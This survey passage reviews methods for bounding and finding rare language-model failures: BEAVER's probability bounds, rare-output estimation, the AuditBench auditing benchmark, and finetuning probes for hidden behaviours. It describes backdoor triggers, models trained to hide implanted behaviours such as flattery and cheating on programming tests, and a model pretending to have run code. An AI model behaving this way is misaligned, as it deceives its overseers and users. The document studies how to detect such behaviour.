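The guarantee starts from a bound on the share of a single region that has the wrong label. If n tests in the region all agree with the label, then with probability 1 − α that share is at most

[ln(1/P) + ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1] / n,

where P is a probability that the Gaussian process supplies. With 100 tests, P = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the limit is about 14%. The rule of three gives 3% for 100 clean random tests. The general theorem behind the formula also concerns randomly drawn tests, while Part-X picks many of its tests deliberately, so it is unclear how well the guarantee holds in practice.

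The assumptions matter because a failure can be narrow. Suppose the score is well above zero across a region, except for a dip below zero that takes up a thousandth of it. A hundred random tests have a 90% chance of missing the dip. If they miss it, a smooth curve through their scores would show no sign of it, and Part-X would probably label the region as satisfying the requirement. Interval bounds rule out this mistake because they cover every point in the region.

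### Bounding the answers to one prompt

For language models, researchers have had more success refining the set of possible answers than the set of possible prompts. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute limits on the per-prompt failure probability that are certain to hold, given a fixed prompt and judge:

1. Start with an empty answer. At this point, the failure probability could be anything from 0% to 100%.
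2. Pick the most probable answer that is still unresolved, whether it is complete or partial.
3. If it is complete, have the judge label it. If it is partial, run the model once to get the probability of every possible next token, and replace the partial answer with all its continuations.
4. Repeat until every unresolved answer has a probability below a chosen tolerance, or the budget runs out.

The failure probability is at least the total probability of the answers labelled as failures. It is at most 100% minus the total for the answers labelled as passes.

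In the paper's worked example, a user asks for a list of files and the model replies with a computer command. Some commands count as failures, including any that delete files. After eight model runs, harmless commands account for 58% of the probability, and a command that deletes users' home folders accounts for 9%. The remaining 33% is unresolved, so the failure probability is between 9% and 42%. Each unresolved answer has a probability of at most 6%.

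BEAVER looks next at the unresolved answer with the highest probability. It has no false alarms to guide its search, because every answer it labels is one the model can give. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method that extends one partial answer per model run can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs. BEAVER therefore resolves probability efficiently, but it is not necessarily the fastest way to find a failure.

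The experiments covered five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and three kinds of failure: revealing one of 3,294 real email addresses, writing code that matches a list of insecure patterns, and writing text that a classifier scores as toxic. Each test used 300 prompts with instructions designed to provoke failures. A prompt counts as risky if its failure probability is certain to be above 10%, safe if that probability is certain to be 10% or less, and undecided otherwise.

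| Target model | Email addresses: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided | Toxicity: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
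| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

The method worked best on email addresses, where answers were at most 16 tokens and a few of them had most of the probability. Each prompt took about 19 model runs and 3.5 seconds on average. For every model, the average gap between the two limits was at most about four percentage points. Code and toxicity prompts, with answers of up to 32 tokens, took about two minutes each, and the average gap for Qwen3-4B was still 22 to 25 points.

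Wadhwa and colleagues report that BEAVER identified 7.6 times as many risky prompts on toxicity as a sampling method did, with less computation. But their sampling method only adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers it has seen, and makes no statistical inference from how often they fail. The budget of 2,500 model runs per prompt allows about 78 answers of 32 tokens each. If 23 of those failed, the 95% confidence interval for the failure probability would be about 20% to 41%, high enough to call the prompt risky. BEAVER's advantage is therefore that its results are certain, and a tester who accepts 95% confidence can probably classify many of the same prompts by plain sampling.

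Plain sampling is also better suited to showing that failures are rare. On insecure code with Qwen3-4B, lowering the tolerance from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 raised the average number of model runs per prompt from about 220 to about 6,100, but narrowed the average gap between the limits only from 39 percentage points to 15. If that trend continued, narrowing the gap to 0.1 points would take over 200 billion runs per prompt. By the rule of three, 3,000 random answers with no failures would put the failure probability below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and would take at most 96,000 runs.

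The gap shrinks when the model samples only from its more likely tokens, as many deployed models do. With one such setting, the average gap on the same code prompts was about one point, and only 9 of the 300 prompts remained undecided. These limits apply only to that setting.

Longer answers remain a problem because the number of possible continuations grows quickly with length. Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer. For two such models, Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 chains of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task, and bounded only the short answer that followed each chain. Their results are therefore certain for each sampled chain but only statistical estimates for the prompt as a whole.

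### Searching for harmful answers

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, explore the same tree of answers but favour branches that look harmful. They collect 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to a prompt and use the difference between the two groups' average internal activations as a "harmful" direction. The search then extends partial answers that are fairly probable and whose activations point in that direction. The total probability of the harmful answers it finds is a lower bound on the failure probability. This bound is valid even if the direction is poor, although a poor direction will probably make it less useful.

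The method gives no upper limit on the probability of a harmful answer, so it cannot show that a prompt is safe. Its lower limits can be tiny. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, it found that Llama-3.2-3B answers one request about explosives harmfully at least 4 times in 10 million. For Phi-4 and a similar request, the lower limit was about 2 in 100 trillion. If the true rate were that low, a service that received the request a billion times a day would produce a harmful answer about once in 120 years. Plain sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers to either request and showed only that the failure probability was below about 5% for Llama and 28% for Phi-4. Each experiment, with several sampling settings, took about an hour on one high-end graphics processor.

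Wadhwa and colleagues built their own version of this method and gave it the same budget per prompt as BEAVER. On 50 toxicity prompts for Gemma-3-12B, their version identified 20 as risky, while BEAVER identified 47. This comparison uses a 10% threshold, which favours a method that resolves the most likely answers first. It is weak evidence of which method is better at finding the very rare failures that Nazeri and colleagues looked for.

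### Why one prompt is not the input space

Angell and colleagues found that just rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer, so a limit for one prompt may not hold for the next. There are also far too many prompts to check one by one. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than 10¹⁰³ prompts of 20 tokens, although most of them are gibberish.

Wadhwa and colleagues use random sampling to extend their results to prompts they didn't test. For each task, they drew 300 prompts from a collection of 4,000 to 10,000, built by combining a few dozen requests with jailbreak instructions. For every model, they conclude with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the email prompts in the collection are risky. This result doesn't carry over to ordinary use, where few people send such prompts. Even if none of the 300 sampled prompts had been risky, up to 1% of the collection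 could still have been, by the rule of three.

Covering many prompts with one proof would require a method like input splitting that works on text. In the ReLU example, one calculation covers every number between 1 and 1.5, but there is no obvious way for one calculation to cover every wording of a request.

One of the contest's benchmarks, safeNLP, is an attempt at this for a small classifier (about 4,000 parameters) that recognizes, for example, when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's proposers generate variations of a sentence, convert each into a list of 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier has to prove that the classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers.

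### Why "harmful" resists a formal definition

Any proof also needs an exact rule for what counts as a failure. "The answer contains one of these 3,294 email addresses" is an exact rule. "The answer is harmful" is not, because harm can depend on whether the answer is correct, who is asking and what they could easily find elsewhere. Even code security has no complete test, since no program can decide for every possible piece of code whether it is secure.

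Researchers therefore substitute a rule that a computer can apply, and their proofs cover only that rule. In most of their experiments, Nazeri and colleagues count an answer as harmful if it contains any of three keywords. One answer they list as harmful includes nitroglycerin, under another name, among the ingredients for making it. For a request about breaking into a neighbour's Wi-Fi, an answer could count as harmful just for naming a common network analysis package.

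Classifiers are more flexible than keywords, but their cutoffs are arbitrary. Wadhwa and colleagues tried several toxicity cutoffs on an earlier set of 318 prompts. When they raised the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.8, the number of risky prompts for Llama-3.1-8B fell from 243 to 201. Both counts are correct for the cutoff used, but the proof doesn't establish which cutoff a developer should use.

Both methods also save computation by rejecting a partial answer as soon as it breaks the rule, on the assumption that nothing the model adds later can make it acceptable. That assumption is reasonable for a leaked password, but an answer that quotes a threat and then explains why it is illegal could count as a failure before the explanation.

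## Can a model's internals show testers where to look?

A proof about one prompt doesn't cover prompts that nobody has thought to test. Suppose someone has tampered with a coding assistant so that it inserts a security hole whenever the prompt contains a certain 20-character password. If each character has 60 possible values, there are more than 10³⁵ passwords, too many to find the right one by searching over prompts. But the mechanism that recognises the password is in the model's weights even when the password isn't in the prompt. A tester who could interpret that mechanism might find the backdoor without triggering it.

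### Estimating what nobody can find

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has built a research programme on this idea. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. A detector flags an output as catastrophic only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to see one, but a tester who knows the structure can measure each condition separately, with about 3 million runs in total. Those runs would produce only about one expected hit per condition, so a reliable estimate would take perhaps 100 times as many, still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸.

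The estimate assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they tend to occur together, the true probability could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. The tester therefore needs to understand the model well enough to know which of its parts vary together. The center imagines an algorithm calculating the estimate from a formal explanation of the network, and doesn't expect people to gain this understanding by reading. The explanation may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible.

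The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* points out that the probability of an output can be easy to estimate even when finding an input that produces it is infeasible. One of its examples is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but treating the codes as random gives the right probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

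A tiny probability of catastrophe offers little reassurance if an attacker knows the password. The center therefore proposes testing on a distribution broad enough to give some probability to any input the model might receive, and checking whether the estimated chance of catastrophe is above zero. For the coding assistant, the method would have to distinguish a probability of around 10⁻³⁵ from zero, which no existing method for trained language models comes close to doing.

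### A test with known answers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran the first controlled comparison between searching inputs and extrapolating from a model's internals. Their models were transformers with one, two or four layers that always output the most likely next token, so all the randomness came from the input. Inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, such as hexadecimal digits, or random capitals after the words "He screamed:". A "failure" meant that the model output one particular token next.

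The models were small enough for the researchers to find the true rates by brute force, using about 4.3 billion random inputs for each of eight input distributions. For each distribution, they picked 256 target tokens with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They gave each method a compute budget equal to about 65,000 runs of the model. With that budget, plain sampling has less than a 1% chance of seeing a target even once if its rate is 1 in 10 million.

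Two of their estimators search for inputs that produce the target, then correct for the search by importance sampling:

- *Token reweighting* works out how much each possible token in each position raises the target's logit on average, and draws the helpful ones more often. It treats positions separately, so it does badly if the target appears only when, say, the last two tokens match.
- A *random walk* replaces one token at a time and favours inputs that give the target a higher logit. It can find combinations of tokens that work together.

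The other two never need to see the target appear. They use *activation extrapolation*, which means fitting a distribution to the model's activations or logits on random inputs and calculating how often that distribution would produce the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. The other, *quadratic logit decomposition* (QLD), has four steps:

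1. Run the model on n random inputs and record its final activation, from which it computes the logits.
2. Split each activation into a part along a direction that favours the target and a remainder.
3. Combine every first part with every remainder, including those from different inputs. With 65,000 inputs this gives over 4 billion combinations.
4. Report the share of combinations that would make the model choose the target.

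The method treats the two parts as independent, but the split guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which is a weaker condition. If the remainder always cancels the first part when that part pushes strongly towards the target, the method will count combinations that never occur, and its estimate will be too high.

Both input-search methods beat QLD, and QLD beat the bell curve, which was barely better than giving the same well-chosen guess for every token. Token reweighting did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. In this first comparison, then, searching inputs worked better than using internals, at least where search could still find triggers. The Alignment Research Center still prefers activation methods, because input search must fail in cases like the hash.

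### How the scoring changed the ranking

In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu challenged this ranking in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Wu and Hilton had scored each estimate by

true rate/estimate − ln(true rate/estimate) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits a safety test. But an estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, and the input-search methods often return zero because they find no input that works. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve, a·xᶜ + b, before scoring them. The curve turns a zero into b, a sensible small number. Choosing a, b and c requires the true rates, which a tester with a real model doesn't have.

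Parulekar and Liu replaced the score with one that stays finite at zero. For a true rate q and an estimate p, it is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p,

multiplied by a factor that stops the commoner targets from dominating the average. The small constant ε keeps the penalty for zero finite, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5 the two cost about the same, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives back the old score.

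They also introduced a new estimator, which applies the splitting method described earlier to activations instead of texts. It fits a heavy-tailed distribution to 65,536 recorded activations, then starts with 2,000 of them and makes random variations guided by that distribution. Each round keeps the 40% closest to producing the target, so a one-in-a-billion target takes about 23 rounds.

The table gives the average loss at α = 1.5, where lower is better.

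| Layers in model | Token reweighting | Random walk | QLD | Activation splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 | 456 | 67 | 17 |
| 2 | 443 | 453 | 54 | 51 |
| 4 | 707 | 380 | 47 | 28 |

At α = 2, input search goes from best to worst. QLD ranks first on all three models because it tends to overestimate and the score now penalizes underestimates heavily. On the one-layer model, QLD's average loss is 8, compared with 670 for activation splitting.

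The reversal is less decisive than it looks. The losses for input search depend heavily on ε, which sets the penalty for an estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public code for QLD, which improved its results. The methods also differed in compute. On the two-layer model, activation splitting took about seven minutes per target, while QLD took 1.3 seconds. Activation splitting also used roughly 40 times as many operations as the random walk. With the same compute, the random walk might have found more triggers. A tester who wants a quick warning and can tolerate false alarms would probably choose QLD, even though activation splitting is less biased.

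The estimates of some true rates are also unreliable, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the tokens with the fewest appearances, activation splitting no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5, though it still beat QLD on the rarest tokens that remained.

Activation splitting relies on an assumption about tails that testers can't confirm from ordinary inputs. On 12 hard targets with hexadecimal inputs, 8% of estimates were at least 1,000 times too low when the method used a heavy-tailed distribution, compared with 92% when it used a bell curve. The method can also reach activations that no actual text produces.

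Neither activation method would be likely to find the password in the coding assistant. Both extrapolate from about 65,000 random inputs, so they can miss triggers that are absent from the sample, as Jones and colleagues' forecasts can. Neither method examines the weights for a hidden rule.

The center has since gone back to simpler networks to try to calculate estimates from the weights alone. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with the known distribution of the inputs and calculate how each layer changes its averages, correlations and some finer details of its shape, without running any inputs through the network. (The first author is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu who worked with Hilton in 2024.)

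On random networks with four hidden layers, this method was 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. A version adapted for rare events, using as much computing as 5,695 samples, kept its error below 30% for events as rare as about 1 in 570,000, which that many samples would almost certainly miss. But the advantage shrinks with depth, and at eight layers the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The networks also had random weights and took random numbers as inputs. Wu and colleagues leave trained networks, the only kind that could contain a learned trigger, as an open problem.

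### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

All these estimators require someone to specify the failure first. An auditor often has to discover the failure, and a model's internals might help with that even if they can't be used to estimate its probability. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models to find out which tools help.

Each model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 implanted behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. To implant each behaviour, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on 40,000 documents that describe it, written as reports of fictional evaluations. They then trained the models not to admit to the behaviour, either by showing them only good answers or by using a method called KTO to penalise confessions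 as well.

The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model and set the target's system prompt, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a run succeeded if a judge model marked any of them correct. The agent did 16 runs on each model with each tool.

| Extra tool | Runs that found the behaviour |
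|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with another model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's next message, with another model writing varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the reply, with another model writing varied prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
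| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. Results didn't improve when the agent wrote its own prompts using the same techniques, so the tools' advantage seems to come from trying many varied prompts. It may also come partly from extra queries, because the 25,000-token limit excluded the tools' output.

Results depended at least as much on how the target model was trained. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but in only 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had KTO training. On the latter, no tool improved on plain chat by more than about two points. Raw text completion succeeded more than 80% of the time on the document-trained models but averaged 58% overall, which implies only about 31% on the others.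 A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will readily write more of them, and a model with a real failure may not have this weakness.

Tools that read or change activations helped mainly on the easiest group, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with KTO training, they made the agent slightly worse. They still clearly helped in some individual cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With plain chat, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into features that people can interpret, the agent saw features related to AI governance, asked about policy and found the behaviour in 8 runs. With each of two black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15.

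This is a limited test of whether internals can reveal hidden triggers. The activation tools were run on 50 generic prompts, so they might have missed a feature that is active only in a special context. The black-box tools could sometimes reveal the context directly. When the models that favoured Anthropic's researchers had to write the user's side of a conversation, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. None of the activation tools helped it find this behaviour.

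### Why good evidence didn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could produce accurate clues when tested alone and still not improve the agent's success rate. One reason was that the agent barely used some tools. It never tried raw text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper model. When the agent could choose the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway.

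Other tools led the agent to waste effort on false leads. A model steered towards honesty often falsely confessed to misbehaviour, which the agent then investigated. When the agent had summaries of Petri's conversations, it questioned the target about a third as often as in plain chat, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. For the model that cares strongly about animal welfare, success fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37.

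The agent also failed to turn clues into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the listed tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for this kind of cheating.

A stronger agent might narrow this gap. Until then, a team that adds an interpretability tool should measure how many failures its auditors find with and without it, since a tool that produces plausible clues can still make them less effective. The benchmark also measures false alarms poorly, because the agent gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones.

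### Testing how easily a model learns a behaviour

In November 2026, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, described a way to use a model's weights without interpreting them. The idea is that a model which already has a behaviour in some contexts should need little training to show it everywhere:

1. Collect a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour.
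2. Train the model on them briefly, but update only a random fraction of the trainable parameters, usually between 3% and 25%.
3. Measure how strongly the behaviour appears on new prompts, and divide by the result of the same training with all the parameters.
4. Compare this ratio with that of a similar model, or with the ratio for behaviours the model isn't thought to have.

If the fraction is too small, nothing learns the behaviour, and if it is too large, everything does.

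They first tried this on five small models that misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. Ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish these models from harmless controls. After they trained 5% of the parameters, each of the five showed its hidden behaviour more strongly than its control did. When they instead trained each model on all five behaviours, four recovered their own behaviour much better than the other behaviours. The exception was laziness, which every model struggled to learn.

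Kane and colleagues then tested AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, with the combination of conversation training and KTO that had been hardest to audit in the Llama versions. Using preregistered criteria, they kept only models that showed their hidden behaviour clearly more than ordinary Qwen3-14B did before any finetuning, and 7 of 13 passed. The training examples were related to the hidden behaviour but did not match it. For the model that opposed AI regulation, for instance, the examples dismissed safety checks and urged rapid deployment. With 10% to 20% of the parameters, all seven models learned these related behaviours more readily than ordinary Qwen did.

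The screening is a reasonable way to check that there is something to detect, but it also removes the models with the weakest behaviour, which are the ones where an auditor would most need a new method. The result therefore doesn't show that the method would work on the other six.

Two further tests used behaviours that nobody had implanted. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. It learned to do so broadly from 15% to 25% of the parameters, while two similar models did not. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code. A large search over prompts had already found this behaviour, but no prompts that made the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the parameters, the ratio was 0.64 for pretending to run code and 0.00 for both lashing out and recommending hard drugs.

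That gap may exist because pretending to run code is easier to learn. It looks like an ordinary helpful answer, whereas the other two behaviours go against the model's safety training. Comparing the same behaviour across models, as with Gemma, avoids this problem, though the models may differ in other ways.

The most revealing fraction also varied between experiments, so an auditor would have to try several. Reporting the one with the largest gap would then produce some false alarms by chance. Kane and colleagues haven't measured how often the method raises false alarms or misses real behaviours. The method also requires examples of the suspected behaviour and doesn't reveal what triggers it. Its most plausible use is to decide which of several suspected behaviours to investigate with a compute-intensive search over prompts. The AuditBench experiments took about 72 hours on one high-end graphics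 processor, or roughly ten hours per behaviour.

### Are implanted behaviours a fair test?

Most of this evidence about auditing comes from behaviours that researchers added to a finished model with a short round of training, which changes a small and fairly readable part of the model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make their models easier to audit than ones whose failures developed gradually. But they also trained their models to hide the behaviour, and models presumably aren't trained to hide most ordinary failures. The same 14 behaviours were more than twice as easy to find after one kind of training as after another, and nobody knows which kind is closer to a frontier model.

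A better test would use failures that arose in ordinary training and that a large prompt search has already found, like the pretended code execution. Researchers could hide these findings from the auditors, then give some auditors internal tools and others only prompts. Both groups should have the same computing budget, including the tools' own queries. The test should also include suspected behaviours that the model seems not to have, to count false alarms. This would show whether auditors find real failures sooner with internal tools than with prompts alone.

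That test would leave open the case of the password, since it would include only failures that a prompt search can find. To study failures that no search can find, researchers still have to implant the trigger themselves. They could do so early in training and then run the usual later stages, which might remove some of the obvious traces of a last-minute addition. If auditors with access to the internals then found the behaviour and auditors with only prompts did not, that would be much stronger evidence for devoting effort to internals than any current result.

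## How should effort be split between cheap and expensive checks?

One hour of an interpretability researcher's time costs as much as thousands of automated tests. A slow check can still be worth running if each use reveals more, but only up to a point. Böhme and Paul worked out where that point lies for ordinary software in *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (2014) and *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing* (2015). If a random test takes 10 milliseconds and the goal is to cover 90% of a program's inputs, a systematic method that takes more than 41 milliseconds per test will be slower on average than random testing, even if it never wastes a test.

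### Where the 41 milliseconds come from

The model divides the input space into k regions. In each region, either every input fails or none does, so one test settles it. Böhme and Paul call the share of inputs in settled regions the "degree of confidence", which differs from the statistical confidence in the rule of three. The systematic method tests each region once, in random order, and each test takes c units of time. Random testing takes one unit per test but repeatedly samples large regions.

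To settle a share x of the input space, the systematic method needs xk tests on average, which take cxk units of time. For random testing, a region with a share p of the inputs is still untested after n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−np). The region therefore adds at most p · e^(−np) to the untested share. This product is largest at p = 1/n, where it equals 1/(en), so all k regions together leave at most k/(en) untested. Setting that equal to 1 − x shows that random testing needs at most k/(e(1 − x)) tests. The systematic method is slower whenever cxk exceeds this number, which means

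c > 1 / (e · x · (1 − x)).

At x = 0.9 the limit is 4.09, hence the 41 milliseconds. (Böhme and Paul's own derivation is longer but reaches the same formula.)

Random testing can also be the better choice when c is well below this limit. If all regions are the same size, the two methods break even at c = −ln(1 − x)/x, which is about 2.6 at 90%, or 26 milliseconds. At 99% the general limit is 37, but in simulations with 1,000 regions and four patterns of region size, the actual break-even point was never above 7.

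The limit on time per test is much looser when the goal is to find as many errors as possible and the errors are in tiny regions. In the most uneven simulation, where a few regions took up most of the input space, random testing found fewer than 3 of 20 errors in 10,000 tests. The systematic method could take up to 100 times as long per test and still find as many errors as random testing.

Böhme and Paul therefore propose starting with random tests and switching to systematic ones when the expected wait for the next new region exceeds the time of one systematic test. If the regions are equal in size and a systematic test takes five times as long as a random one (c = 5), the switch comes once random testing has reached 80% of the regions. In their simulations, this hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods and often beat both.

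### Do the assumptions hold for prompts?

The main assumption fails because one test can't settle even a single prompt that produces a harmful answer once in 100 samples, let alone a whole region of such prompts. The true regions are also unknown, so any practical method will test some of them twice and miss others. Böhme and Paul note that this makes the maximum worthwhile effort per test lower than their formula suggests. The hybrid also needs a way to recognise a new region, and for text the tester would have to use clusters of similar prompts in place of the true regions.

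Uniform random draws are less of a problem, because the tester can again measure regions by their share of real use.

So we can still compare the time spent choosing a test with the time spent running it for language models, though the 41 milliseconds don't transfer. The slowest distance measure in Yoon and colleagues' experiments took about 0.13 seconds to choose each input. If running the model and judging its answer takes five seconds, c is only 1.03, so even a small improvement in the choice of tests is worth the extra time.

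Human testers are at the other extreme. At the prices quoted earlier, a conversation with a human evaluator costs $5 and an automated one about 0.16 cents, excluding the target model's computing. By the formula, that ratio of about 3,000 is justified only when the goal is to cover about 99.99% of use, so automated tests are the better choice for covering ordinary use. For discovery, a human test is better value only if it is about 3,000 times as likely to expose a new failure, for example 3% compared with 1 in 100,000.

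### Cheap runs that choose the expensive ones

Testers can combine the two methods through *multifidelity testing*, which uses many quick, approximate runs to decide where to make a few accurate ones. Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues tried this at Waymo, a self-driving car company, on 44,911 short segments of recorded driving (*Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling*, 2024).

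A full test of a segment used 32 simulations. The researchers recorded how close the car came to a collision in each, measured in time, and scored the segment by the 25th percentile of these values. They set the failure threshold so that 1% of segments failed. A reduced test used only 5 of the 32 simulations, so it took 5/32 of the effort.

The method repeats three steps:

1. A Gaussian process predicts every segment's failure probability p from 12 numbers that summarise the scene. It treats a cheap score as the full score plus an error of its own.
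2. The method picks the test, cheap or full, that promises the largest drop in the average of p(1 − p) per unit of cost.
3. It runs a batch of these tests and updates the predictions.

The budget for this stage equalled 50 full tests, or 320 cheap ones, and the first 20 units went to random segments. Sinha and colleagues then ran about 2,250 full tests, using the predictions as a proposal distribution for importance sampling. The table shows the share of all failures that these tests found, followed by the variance of the estimated failure rate divided by the square of the true rate.

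| How the first stage chose its tests | Full tests only | Cheap and full tests |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 36.8% / 0.057 | 46.0% / 0.014 |
| Adaptively | 38.8% / 0.0097 | 51.1% / 0.0085 |

Plain sampling found 4.8% of the failures. Most of the improvement in discovery came from using a predictive model. Cheap tests then added 9 to 12 percentage points, and adaptive choice added only 2 to 5. Adaptive choice mattered more for measuring the failure rate.

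Sinha and colleagues also report 15 times less variance than plain sampling, which probably overstates the gain. Their baseline had a relative variance of 0.135, but the standard formula gives about 0.044 for 2,250 even draws from a pool with a 1% failure rate. The baseline drew segments according to random scores, which would add variance. Compared with even draws, the gain is about fivefold.

### What is a cheap simulator for a language model?

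The closest equivalent is to sample fewer outputs per prompt. In Broadwater and Broadwater's experiment, five outputs per prompt would have caught about half of the Qwen prompts that failed at least once in 150 outputs. But Sinha and colleagues' method, like Part-X, needs a graded score, which yes-or-no labels don't provide.

Other candidates for the cheap test are a smaller model from the same family, simulated tools in place of real ones, or the first few turns of a long conversation. A calculation shows whether a candidate is good enough. Let c be the cost of a cheap test as a share of the cost of a full one, f the share of scenarios that the cheap test flags for a full test, and r the share of all failures that it flags. Screening finds r/(c + f) times as many failures as running full tests on random scenarios for the same money.

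Suppose a full agent test costs $10, a version with simulated tools costs 50 cents, and 1% of scenarios fail. With $10,000, a team that runs only full tests can cover 1,000 scenarios and find 10 failures. If the team instead screens with the cheap version and runs full tests only on the 10% of scenarios it flags, each scenario costs $1.50 on average, so the team can screen about 6,670. It will find about 40 failures if the flagged scenarios include 60% of the failures, but only about 8 if they include 12%, which is fewer than without screening.

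The value of r is hard to measure because the cheap test misses failures that appear only with real tools. A team therefore has to run some full tests on scenarios that the cheap test did not flag.

### Judge errors when failures are rare

An automated judge is also a cheap check, and human review is the expensive one. Suppose 100,000 outputs include 10 real failures, and the judge catches 80% of failures (its *recall*) and flags 1% of safe outputs (its false-positive rate). It will flag 8 real failures and about 1,000 safe outputs, so fewer than one flag in 100 is real. If 5% of outputs were failures, more than 80% of the judge's flags would be real.

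Counting flags would also put the failure rate at 1%, a hundred times too high. The standard correction is

true rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

This works well for common failures, but for rare ones the tester needs to know the false-positive rate almost exactly. If the tester believes the rate is 1.0% and it is really 1.1%, the corrected estimate is still about 14 times too high. Even if the tester knows the exact rate, the number of false flags varies by about 32 from one sample to the next, which is far more than the 8 real ones.

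Sampling a prompt repeatedly raises the chance that it is wrongly flagged. With the false-positive rate of 0.1% from the earlier example, 14% of wholly safe prompts get at least one flag in 150 outputs. Requiring two flags lowers this to about 1%, but it also lowers the chance of catching a prompt that fails 1% of the time from 78% to 44%, even if the judge misses no failures. The two-flag rule also doesn't filter out mistakes that the judge repeats on the same prompt.

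The share of flags that turn out to be real varies widely. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) describes an automated search for attacks on an agent with tools. The most elaborate version of the search reported 26 findings, of which 5 were real attacks, all of one type. Three shorter, simpler runs, which together took the same time, reported 7 findings, 3 of them real attacks, covering two types. The numbers are small, but they show why the raw count of findings is a bad way to compare search methods.

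At the other end, Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 open-source software vulnerabilities that it rated high or critical. Reviewers, mostly at six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of them and confirmed 90.6% as real and 62.4% as high or critical. These figures don't measure how many vulnerabilities the model missed. Even with so few false alarms, people had checked less than a third of the list. Anthropic's *Using LLMs to secure source code* (2026) says the bottleneck has moved from finding flaws to verifying, ranking and fixing them.

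### Dividing human review

Human reviewers can read the outputs that the judge flagged, or look for failures among those it passed. For the 100,000 outputs above, the two groups look like this:

| | Flagged | Unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 1,008 | 98,992 |
| Real failures | 8 | 2 |
| Average reviews per failure found | 126 | about 49,500 |
| Share of reviews under Neyman allocation | 17% | 83% |

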